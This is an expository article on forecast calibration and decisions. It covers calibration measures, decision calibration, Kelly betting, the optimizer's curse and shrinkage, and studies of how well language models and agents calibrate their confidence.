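ECE and CDL have the opposite weakness, because nobody can estimate them from a record without bins. Bairaktari and colleagues give an example of perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two forecasts in a record are identical, so each has one outcome, and its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. The CDL calculated from the record is at least 1/9, however long the record, although the true value is zero. They conclude that no measure can both limit the swap regret of people who act on the exact forecasts and approach zero in long records of calibrated forecasts.

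They avoid the problem by changing how people use the forecasts. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), works as follows:

1. Round each forecast up or down at random to a multiple of 1/m, with odds that leave its average unchanged.
2. Calculate the approximate CDL of the rounded forecasts, ignoring errors small enough to come from the rounding.
3. Repeat with *m* equal to 2, 4, 8 and so on, and choose the *m* for which the larger of this loss and 1/m is smallest. That larger figure is the SCDL.

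Rounding the forecasts in the same way before applying the plug-in rule keeps swap regret to at most four times the SCDL. The table compares the SCDL with other measures, including the *cutoff calibration error*, which limits only the gain from corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order.

| Measure | Does a low value limit the loss in every decision? | Estimation error with *T* forecasts |
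|---|---|---|
| CDL | Yes | Does not shrink |
| Smooth calibration error | No | 1/√T |
| Its square root | Yes, if users add noise | 1/T^(1/4) |
| Cutoff calibration error | Only for order-preserving corrections | 1/√T |
| Binned ECE | Yes, if users round | 1/T^(1/3) |
| SCDL | Yes, if users round | 1/√T, times a logarithm of T |

SCDL's advantage over binned ECE may appear only in very long records. If we ignore the unknown constants, the logarithm keeps SCDL's theoretical error above that of binned ECE until *T* passes about 20 million. In simulations with 1,000 forecasts, SCDL varied least from sample to sample in three of four settings. But when Bairaktari and colleagues reversed a model's forecasts and compared each measure with the swap regret in one fixed decision, binned ECE followed the regret closely and SCDL only moderately. The guarantee is also loose for the grower, because an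 SCDL of 0.01 allows a swap regret of up to 4 a night, when the total cost under Model A is 6. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, which it also presents as both possible to estimate and informative about decisions.

### Many outcomes

Checking calibration is harder when there are more than two outcomes, because the forecast is a list of probabilities and full calibration requires each list to match how often the outcomes occur when that list is forecast. If forecasters round to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts for frost or no frost, 286 for four diagnoses and 92,378 for ten. With so many possible forecasts, most will be given in few cases or none.

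Roth and Shi report that, with the best method known in 2024, the average calibration error for a forecast of *d* numbers shrinks as T^(−1/(2d+1)), where T is the number of forecasts. If we ignore constants, reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 1,000 forecasts when *d* is 1 and 10 million when *d* is 3.

Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, *decision calibration*, in 2021. It sorts the forecasts by the action that they lead to and requires only the average forecast within each group to match the average outcome. In the slightly stronger version that later work uses, the condition for every action *a* is

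E[ 1{a is the plug-in action for f} · (Y − f) ] = 0

Here *f* is the forecast, *Y* is the outcome, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. With four diagnoses and four actions, someone checking the forecasts needs to examine 4 groups instead of 286.

Suppose the service gives 4% on half of the nights below the grower's threshold and 9% on the other half, while the true frequencies are 12% and 1%. Both forecasts are badly wrong, but the forecasts and the true frequencies both average 6.5%, so this part of the record is decision-calibrated for the grower. It would probably not be decision-calibrated for a neighbour with a threshold of 5%, who would protect on the nights marked 9% but not on those marked 4%.

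*Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) takes a related approach. The user fixes a list of utilities before the check. The check then compares the average utility the forecasts imply with the average utility people get.

### The worst case under partial calibration

Decision calibration doesn't guarantee that the plug-in rule is the best one. In this example, the plug-in rule leaves the crop alone and costs the grower 6.5 a night, while protecting the crop when the forecast is 4% but not when it is 9% would cost 5.5. But a grower who knows only that the forecasts are decision-calibrated has no reason to choose this odd rule, which would cost 9.5 if the forecasts were exactly right.

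*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general rule. It describes a calibration guarantee as a list of tests, each of which requires the forecast errors to average zero when weighted by a particular function of the forecast. The relations between forecasts and true frequencies that pass all the tests form an ambiguity set. The rule chooses the policy whose average utility is highest under the worst relation in the set, as maxmin expected utility does. If the list includes every possible test, the set contains only the relation in which the forecasts are right, and the rule becomes the plug-in rule. If the list is empty, the set contains every relation, so the rule ignores the forecast and guards against the worst outcome.

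Between these extremes, the best policy replaces each forecast with the least favourable probability, subject to penalties that keep the replacements consistent with the tests. It then acts as if that probability, which may differ from the forecast, were correct. For example, if the service guarantees only that forecasts between 5% and 15% are right on average, and these forecasts average 9%, a grower who plans for the worst case treats them all as 9% and does not protect the crop even when the forecast is 14%. If the service guarantees only that the overall average of 20% is right, the grower protects the crop every night.

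Kiyani and colleagues prove that the policy becomes the plug-in rule as soon as the list of tests includes those for decision calibration, rather than approaching it gradually as the list grows. When a group of forecasts all lead to the same action, the average utility in the group depends only on how often each outcome occurs there. Decision calibration fixes those frequencies, so the plug-in rule gets the same average utility under every relation in the set, which in the grower's example is a cost of 6.5. One of those relations is that the forecasts are exactly right. No rule beats the plug-in rule under that relation, so no rule can have a better worst case.

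The plug-in rule, which acts as if the forecast were correct, remains the best worst-case choice when more calibration tests are added, because the forecasts may still be exactly right. A service can therefore test its forecasts against several users' decisions at once, and this holds for each of them. Earlier work showed only that decision calibration prevents swap regret. The new result covers every rule based on the forecast, but it assumes a finite number of actions and a user who maximises expected utility.

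### A test of the robust rule

Users often cannot ask for decision-calibrated forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues therefore use a property that a common training method produces automatically. If a model's last layer is linear and training has minimised squared error, the forecast errors average zero when weighted by the forecasts. They trained small neural networks on daily bike-sharing records, to decide how much bike capacity to provide, and on Californian house prices, to decide how much to invest. Each decision had three levels. They tested both rules on ordinary data and on two altered versions. Each altered version was the worst possible for one of the rules among shifts that keep the calibration property.

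| Data | Test | Plug-in utility | Robust utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bike sharing | Worst shift for the plug-in rule | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Bike sharing | Worst shift for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| House prices | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| House prices | Worst shift for the plug-in rule | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| House prices | Worst shift for the robust rule | 0.160 | 0.164 |

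On the bike data, the robust rule's utility is about 2% lower than the plug-in rule's in ordinary conditions and about 5% higher in the plug-in rule's worst case. If only these two cases were possible, the robust rule would do better on average only when the worst case had a probability above 37%. For house prices, the threshold is 45%. The results agree with the theory, but the researchers built the shifts from the same theory, so the test does not show how often such shifts occur.

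### Adjusting the threshold

Sometimes the user knows roughly how large the calibration error may be, but not its direction. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, calculate the threshold that minimises the largest regret for yes-or-no decisions. Let *t* be the usual threshold and α the largest error at any forecast. When *t* is below one half, the adjusted threshold is

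- *t* if t ≥ α
- 2t − α if *t* is between α/2 and α
- 0 if t ≤ α/2

If the grower's forecasts may be wrong by up to 15 points, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%, so the grower protects the crop at a forecast of 6%. At a forecast of 5%, the true chance could be anything from 0% to 20%. If it is 0%, protecting costs 10 more than leaving the crop alone. If it is 20%, leaving the crop alone costs 10 more on average than protecting, so the two regrets are equal. The threshold falls only because a probability cannot go below 0. If the error is at most 5 points, underestimates and overestimates balance, and the threshold stays at 10%. High thresholds move towards 1 in the same way, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

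The adjustment can increase costs because it uses only the size of the error. Model B's largest error is 25 points, so under the formula the grower protects every night at a cost of 10, compared with 8 under the ordinary threshold. Rothblum and Yona also derive a threshold from the ECE, but for an ECE of 0.088 it stays at 10%. Recalibrating Model B's forecasts would reduce the cost to 6, so it is the better choice for a grower with enough records.

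One experiment used data on 2,159 patients with brain injuries to predict death within six months. Adjusting for expected calibration error (ECE) helped when the training set was small, but with more data, a large adjustment reduced the model's benefit. Adjusting for the largest calibration error often made decisions worse. The model was poorly calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds using it was worse than treating everyone or no one. Adjusting for an ECE of 0.2 almost eliminated that harm.

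### When the forecast covers only part of the problem

A calibrated probability may also leave out something that the decision depends on. In the ski-rental problem, a skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski can rent for 1 a day or buy skis for *b*. Renting for *b* days and then buying never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. Vitercik and colleagues add a calibrated probability *v* that the skier will ski for more than *b* days. This forecast doesn't give the probability of each possible number of days, so the skier cannot calculate the expected cost of each plan.

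Their method guards against the worst case for the missing part. If *v* is at most 80%, the skier rents for *b* days before buying. If *v* is higher, the skier buys after b√((1 − v)/v) days. With skis that cost 10 days' rent and a 90% forecast, that is after 3.3 days. The average ratio of the skier's cost to the best cost in hindsight is at most

1 + min( v, 2√(v(1 − v)) )

The guarantee is 1.6 at a forecast of 90% and never more than 1.8. No other rule that fixes the buying day from the forecast has a better general guarantee. If the forecasts may be miscalibrated by up to α, the method adds α to both *v* and 1 − *v*, which weakens the guarantee accordingly.

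Vitercik and colleagues also compare calibrated forecasts with conformal intervals for the number of days. If a fifth of skiers stay long and the rest leave early, an interval with more than 80% coverage may have to include both possibilities, and the skier falls back on renting for *b* days. They prove that calibrated forecasts do better in such cases, provided the forecasts are accurate. With a fifth of skiers staying long, the proof requires a Brier score below 0.01. Forecasting 20% for everyone would give a score of 0.16.

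They tested the method on rides from New York's Citi Bike scheme, treating payment by the minute as renting and a day pass as buying. With forecasts from a small neural network, the calibrated method had the lowest cost ratio on average, ahead of the conformal method and the rule that ignores forecasts. The ranking depended on the break-even point and the distribution of ride lengths.

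## What overconfidence costs

The grower has only two actions, so a wrong probability costs nothing unless the error moves it across the threshold. Many other decisions are about amounts, such as how much an investor buys or a bettor stakes, and the best amount changes whenever the probability does. Every error then costs something, and the costs compound when each bet uses the money left from the last one.

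### How fast a bettor's money grows

Suppose a market sells a contract that pays 1 if an event happens. Its price *m* is in effect the market's probability for the event. A second contract costs 1 − *m* and pays 1 if the event doesn't happen. A bettor believes the probability is *q* and will face many such bets. Betting everything on the more attractive contract each time gives the highest average wealth, but a single loss leaves the bettor with nothing. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed maximising the growth rate instead, the average logarithm of the factor by which a bet multiplies the bettor's wealth.

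Kelly's rule is to spend a share *q* of wealth on the first contract and 1 − *q* on the second. Kelly remarked that the gambler "ignores the posted odds", but the price still determines how much of the two holdings cancels out. At a price of 0.5, a bettor with a belief of 0.55 spends 55% of their wealth on one contract and 45% on the other. The 45% in each returns 90% of the bettor's wealth whatever happens, so only the remaining 10% is at risk.

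The bettor's wealth changes by a factor of q/m if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the growth rate is

g = p ln(q/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))

Since q/m equals p/m divided by p/q, its logarithm is ln(p/m) − ln(p/q). The other term splits in the same way, which gives

g = D(p‖m) − D(p‖q)

where D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The most that anyone can earn is therefore D(p‖m), and a wrong belief costs exactly D(p‖q). *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) describes growth as the bookmaker's distance from the truth minus the gambler's. A bettor can be quite inaccurate and still make money, provided the price is worse.

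The table applies the formula to a price of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.55. The last column assumes that the bettor starts with 100 and wins 550 of 1,000 bets.

| Belief | Stake | Growth per bet | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.0050 − 0.0013 = 0.0038 | 4,260 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.0050 | 15,000 |
| 0.575 | 15% | 0.0037 | 4,190 |
| 0.60 | 20% | −0.0001 | 87 |
| 0.65 | 30% | −0.0162 | 0.00001 |

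A bettor with a belief of 0.525 gets three quarters of the best possible growth rate. One with a belief of 0.65 almost certainly loses nearly everything, despite taking the right side of every bet. Each of this bettor's bets still raises average wealth by 3%, but only because a few extremely lucky runs end with enormous sums.

### Too much and too little

Call p − 0.5 the bettor's *edge*. For small edges at even odds, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives an approximate growth rate that we can write as

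g ≈ 2 · (true edge)² − 2 · (believed edge − true edge)²

The second term is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size, as the rows for 0.525 and 0.575 show. But underestimates can do only limited harm, because a bettor who sees no edge doesn't bet and loses nothing. Overestimates have no such limit. Growth reaches zero when the believed edge is about twice the true one, and when it is three times the true one, the bettor loses about three times as fast as a correct bettor gains. A bettor who gives a win a probability of exactly 1 stakes everything and is ruined by the first loss. Calibration Decision Loss does not cover this case, because it considers only payoffs between 0 and 1, and a logarithm has no lower limit.

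Errors in the estimated probability can cost the bettor money even if they average zero. Suppose the bettor estimates the probability from 100 past results, which gives a standard error of 5 points, and bets only when the estimate is above 0.5. Averaging the approximation over the possible estimates gives a growth rate of 0.0012 per bet, about a quarter of the best possible rate. With 25 past results, the growth rate is about −0.007 per bet.

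The bettor's own calculations don't reveal the problem. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) proves that a wrong investment portfolio appears to beat the best one when judged by the beliefs that led to it. In the table, a bettor with a belief of 0.65 expects a growth rate of 0.046 per bet, which is 0.021 higher than they expect for someone who bets on 0.55, but their actual growth rate is 0.021 lower than that person's.

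### Staking a fraction

Experienced bettors usually stake a fixed fraction of the amount given by Kelly's rule. The table shows growth per bet for the same true probability of 0.55.

| Belief | Full stake | Half | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 0.0038 | 0.0022 | 0.0012 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 | 0.0022 |
| 0.60 | −0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 |
| 0.65 | −0.0162 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 |

Betting half the Kelly stake gives up a quarter of the growth if the belief is right. If the believed edge is two or three times too large, the half stake produces a substantial gain where the full stake would produce a loss. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an AI agent for prediction markets, uses a quarter of the Kelly stake because the probability is an estimate.

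If q is the bettor's probability and m is the market's, Kelly's stake is (q − m)/(1 − m), so staking a fraction *c* of it is the same as staking the full Kelly amount with a probability of cq + (1 − c)m. A half-Kelly bettor therefore acts on a probability midway between their own and the market's. Averaging helps when the two probabilities have different errors, which partly cancel. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) gives an example in which halving the stakes left growth at zero, because the trader still bet too much on the losing side. With estimates that were no better but less correlated with the market's, half-Kelly growth was positive.

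Betting less cannot give a bettor an advantage over the odds. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI models a simulated bankroll, football data and real odds for the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs each. Every model lost money on average, from 7.9% to 89.6% of the bankroll, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. Many of the models had found strategies that were profitable in tests on past seasons.

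The growth formula explains much of the result. *Log loss* is the average of −ln of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Subtracting the market's log loss from a model's gives an estimate of D(p‖q) − D(p‖m), which is the negative of the growth rate. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the market, by 0.016 to 0.080, and the models with larger gaps lost more. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% added to the losses.

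*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four AI agents bet on the tournament's 104 matches. All their profit came from bets on the side the market favoured. Bets against the market returned between −24% and +33%, and the only positive return came from five bets. A forecaster who looks for the largest gaps between their own probability and the price will find both good opportunities and their own largest mistakes.

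### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens whenever someone chooses the option with the best estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest of several is usually too high, because an option is more likely to rank first when error raises its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

Suppose the grower tries ten kinds of frost cover that are equally good, and each trial's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then the covers' true value plus the largest of the ten errors.

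| Options compared | Average overstatement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The overstatement never exceeds √(2 ln *n*) for *n* options, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to study how AI systems select answers. The overstatement therefore grows slowly as *n* increases, but even a careful search through many options produces a large error if each estimate is noisy.

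Even when the options are not equally good, choosing the one with the highest unbiased estimate does not understate its value on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that holds for any true values. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. The overstatement is therefore at least the error in the best option's estimate, which is zero on average.

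Differences between the options' true values reduce the effect because luck then decides fewer choices. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 instead of 0.85, and the best option wins 73% of the time. The 0.54 was printed as 0.22 in 2006, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that a simulation error had made it too low. Shared errors also reduce the effect. If a mild winter made all ten covers look better by the same amount, choosing among them would not add to that error.

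### The shrinkage correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism by combining it with a prior. Suppose the true values of the options are spread around an average μ₀ with standard deviation τ, and each estimate *V* adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. We want the weight *w* that makes μ₀ + w(V − μ₀) as close as possible to the true value. Its average squared error is

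(1 − w)²τ² + w²σ²

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between options and the second is the cost of believing noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If both distributions are normal, the corrected estimate is also the Bayesian posterior mean. It lies between the raw estimate and the average, and is closer to the average when the noise is large.

Suppose new covers save the grower 0 a year on average compared with the present ones, with a standard deviation of 10, and a trial's error has a standard deviation of 20. The shrinkage weight w is then 100/500, or 0.2. The estimates have a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4, so the best of ten covers appears to save 1.54 × 22.4 = 34 a year on average, but its true saving averages a fifth of that, or 7. If replacing the covers costs 20 a year, the change appears to gain 14 a year but loses 13 on average.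 After shrinkage, a cover needs a raw estimate above 100 to justify the change.

Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first. Suppose one cover's estimate is 10 with an error of 5, and another's is 12 with an error of 20. Shrinkage reduces these estimates to 8 and 2.4, so the grower should choose the first cover.

The same formula can also be used to choose a Kelly fraction. If true probabilities are spread around market prices with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the bettor's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points, *w* is one half. The bettor should then move their estimate halfway back to the price, which is the same as staking half of Kelly. A bettor with larger errors should stake a smaller fraction.

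One way to set the prior is to estimate its variance from the options themselves, by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the estimates. This is less reliable with ten estimates than with the thousands of past experiments that some companies have. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) developed a version for online experiments at Meta, where the same test is often used both to select a change and to measure its effect. They warn that the results are sensitive to the prior, and let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments to limit the damage from a bad one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that a method suited to valuing the winner accurately does not necessarily minimise regret.

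### Unbiased or calibrated

Readers often find the curse puzzling because the estimates are unbiased. Unbiasedness means that if we fix the true value and repeat the trial, the estimates average to the truth:

E[V | true value] = true value

The grower needs the reverse, which is that among options with a given set of estimates, the true values average to those estimates:

E[true value of option i | V₁, …, Vₙ] = Vᵢ, for every i

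This condition is a form of calibration, and it removes the optimizer's curse. The estimates determine which option the grower chooses, and under the condition, that option's expected true value given all the estimates equals its own estimate. The average overstatement is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so zero overall. Shrunken estimates satisfy the condition if the prior is right.

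The condition has to hold given all the estimates together. Suppose two covers are the same product under different names, and the product is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Each cover has its own tester, who is right 80% of the time and reports 8 if the cover seems good and 2 if not. The testers' errors are independent. Each tester is calibrated, since covers reported at 8 are worth 8 on average and covers reported at 2 are worth 2. But the higher of the two reports averages 5.96, while the product is worth 5 on average, so the grower would need to combine both reports before choosing.

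Decision calibration also prevents the curse for the decisions it covers, because it makes the predicted utility of each chosen action correct on average.

### When a learned score does the choosing

Machine learning makes the curse more common because a model can easily score thousands of options. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in systems that improve themselves. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, a program scored them on the same small set of test questions, and the system kept the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 questions the system had never used.

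A pre-registered study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. When the system selected on 16 questions, its own score exceeded its accuracy on the new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used tool that rewrites instructions in a similar way. The table shows GEPA's improvement with 16 questions for selection.

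| Task | Gain on the selection questions | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Classifying banking queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 questions, the two columns differed by at most 3 points. GEPA uses these scores to select, while the gains its developers published come from separate tests.

Correcting the score improved the reported gains more than it improved the choice of versions. A rule that kept a change only when its shrunken gain was positive ended 2.1 points below the rule of keeping whatever scored best, though the difference could be due to chance. One reason may be that a lucky version's inflated score makes it harder for later versions to win by luck. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5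 points to 5.7. For anyone who only wants to know whether the system improved, testing on fresh questions is more dependable than correcting the score.

Hu and Tang's cases mostly concern noise, which shrinks as the number of test questions grows. A learned score can also be wrong in a systematic way. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes *N* answers and a second model, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that the average true quality of the selected answer is

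V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du

where Q(u) is the average true quality of answers whose score is at quantile *u*. With 64 answers, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. More answers can therefore lower the true quality only if quality turns down somewhere as the score rises, and a fault confined to the highest scores barely affects ordinary tests of a reward model.

How well picking the highest-scoring answer works depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. If the errors are normal and independent of quality, a higher score is always evidence of a better answer, and choosing from more answers keeps helping. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and as the number of answers grows, the selected one eventually becomes no better than a random one. If errors are larger for bad answers, selection can be worse than choosing at random.

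Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models and found them only in code generation. They also tested four reward models on 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no decline in accuracy was statistically clear. One model that saw only the answers was most accurate when choosing from 4 candidates, and its share of correct choices was 6 percentage points lower with 256. The evidence supports checking the top scores before increasing *N*, but not a general rule against large searches.

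### When a fresh sample does not help

Hu and Tang could check the result because a program can run the selected instructions on new questions. A planner who assigns people to treatments or places sees only the outcome of the assignment that happened, so researchers often fill in the missing outcomes with a predictive model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, reviewed 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that 53 did this, 35 of them with the same model that had chosen the policy.

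Splitting the data and fitting a second model is the usual defence. It corrects for noise but not for a mistake that both models share. Bastani and colleagues give an example that we can apply to heaters. Suppose the value of the crop saved rises steadily from 0 with the heaters off to 100 at 98% power, then drops to 0 at full power because the heat scorches the fruit. A straight line through the origin fits data from all settings with a typical error of about 8. It leads us to choose full power, where it predicts a value of 99 but the actual value is 0. Fitting a second line to another sample gives the same prediction.

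They then simulated placing refugees in 43 American locations, using the characteristics of real arrivals. They built the simulation so that no placement policy could raise the overall employment rate. The standard method still estimated gains of about 60%, even with accurate and calibrated models. Published studies of the real problem report gains of 22% to 75%.

The simulation shows that the method can produce a false gain of that size, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false. *Inverse probability weighting* avoids predicted outcomes by using only the people whose actual placement matches the proposed one, and it gives each person more weight the less likely that placement was. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) applied this method and variants of it to the original American data and found gains similar to those first reported.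 The weighted estimates can be noisy with 43 locations, but the agreement is good evidence that much of the original gain was real.

### Errors that change no action

Overconfidence does no harm when the correct probability would lead to the same decision. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. At even odds, believing a probability is 0.65 when it is really 0.55 doesn't change his bet, though the same error would ruin a gambler who reinvested.

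Inflated estimates also don't always change which option is selected. If all ten frost covers have the same prior and the same amount of noise, shrinkage lowers every estimate without changing their order, so a grower who must buy one should buy the same cover either way. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that exaggerates them without changing their order selects the same answers. GEPA improved question classification by half as much as its own score indicated, but adopting the new instructions was still right. On the mathematics task, an inflated score led to instructions that were slightly worse than the old ones.

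## How well calibrated current models are

A model can be accurate and still badly overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo and colleagues, 2017) found that the deep image classifiers of the time gave their answers much higher probabilities than their accuracy justified, while a small network of a 1990s design was close to calibrated. The paper's remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a single number T, the temperature, which the user fits to held-out cases. A T above 1 moves every forecast towards an even split without changing the ranking of the answers.

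For a frost model, this means replacing the score z with z/T. If T is 1.5, the overconfident Model B's 95% forecast becomes 88%. Its 8% forecast becomes 16%, which is correctly above the grower's 10% threshold. Its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 8.8 points to 4.9, and its cost falls from 8 a night to 6. Forecasts of 0% stay at 0% for any T, although frost follows 1% of them.

### Confidence in an answer

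Language models can report a probability in words, so researchers can ask them how sure they are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven models from 2025 and earlier in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had fixed their main analyses in advance. The models reported 88% confidence in their preferred answers on average and were right 79% of the time.

The gap depended on difficulty. Most models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school entrance test and underconfident on science trivia. To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability came from US life tables. For the one-year range, average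 confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on these questions, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy between easy and hard questions. A model's measured overconfidence therefore depends on how hard the test is, so a figure from one test does not carry over to another.

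ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. They wrote the questions themselves and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. Some need calculation or spatial reasoning. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that are nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table shows some of the results.

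| Who answered | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 83% | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 | 71% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 77% | 0.067 |
| Random guesser who reports 25% | 0.188 | 25% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55% | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the random guesser, but that comparison is a poor test of calibration. Someone who is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet has a Brier score of 0.21, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse as their accuracy gets closer to 50%. It is fairer to compare each model with a forecaster who has the same accuracy and always reports it as their confidence. Of the five models, only Flash-Lite did much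 worse than that forecaster.

The "unknowable" questions were also easier than their name suggests. A model that answered every question in the other three groups correctly and guessed at random on these would score about 81%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher. The models often reported 25% confidence on these questions but were right more than 25% of the time. The human baseline was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who cannot represent people in general. All 15 models are older than the strongest ones now available.

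Unlike a model answering a multiple-choice question, an agent at work has to find the evidence first. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Sánchez asked six agents 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, three times each, and had them rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. The agents had only the documents they needed in the easier version, but had to search for them among irrelevant ones in the harder version.

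In the easier version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported 90 or more for 97 answers, with an average of 94.5, and 95% of those were right. In the harder version, Fable 5's answers with a confidence of 90 or more averaged 93.5, and 89% were right. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and checking an answer costs 10. Someone who trusted GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.5 would not check, but its 17% error rate makes checking worthwhile. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported confidence is also nearly always the same, so it gives little help in deciding which answers to check.

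In the harder version, the six agents gave a numerical confidence for 167 wrong answers, and the confidence was 80 or more for 72% of them. That share is probably too high, because the grading program rejected some correct answers over their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". With provisional corrections, the share falls to about half. Sánchez does not rank the agents, since most of the differences between them could be due to chance.

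### Predicting success before trying

A forecast of success made before the work starts would help a user decide which tasks to give an agent. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested such forecasts on tasks that agents do by typing commands into a terminal. Each model read the task description and gave its probability of success. The researchers also ran each model on each task 32 times. The table shows how far the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate, in percentage points.

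| Model | Easier set of 100 tasks | Harder set of 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (large) | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B (small) | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | 38 | 41 |

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the harder set, the models' forecasts fell by less than their success rates, which is the hard-easy effect again. GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the test. It solved 62% of the harder tasks on a single attempt, compared with 87% for the best systems, so the study doesn't show how well the strongest agents forecast.

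The largest gap between forecast and result comes from research mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, all in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes using calculus. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, removed eight that already had a solution and five whose wording was faulty. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle nearly 54 of the remaining 87, but over the next three weeks it settled 9, with computer-checked proofs.

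| Forecast chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60% to 69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70% to 79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80% to 89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The average forecast was 61.7% and the success rate was 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093.

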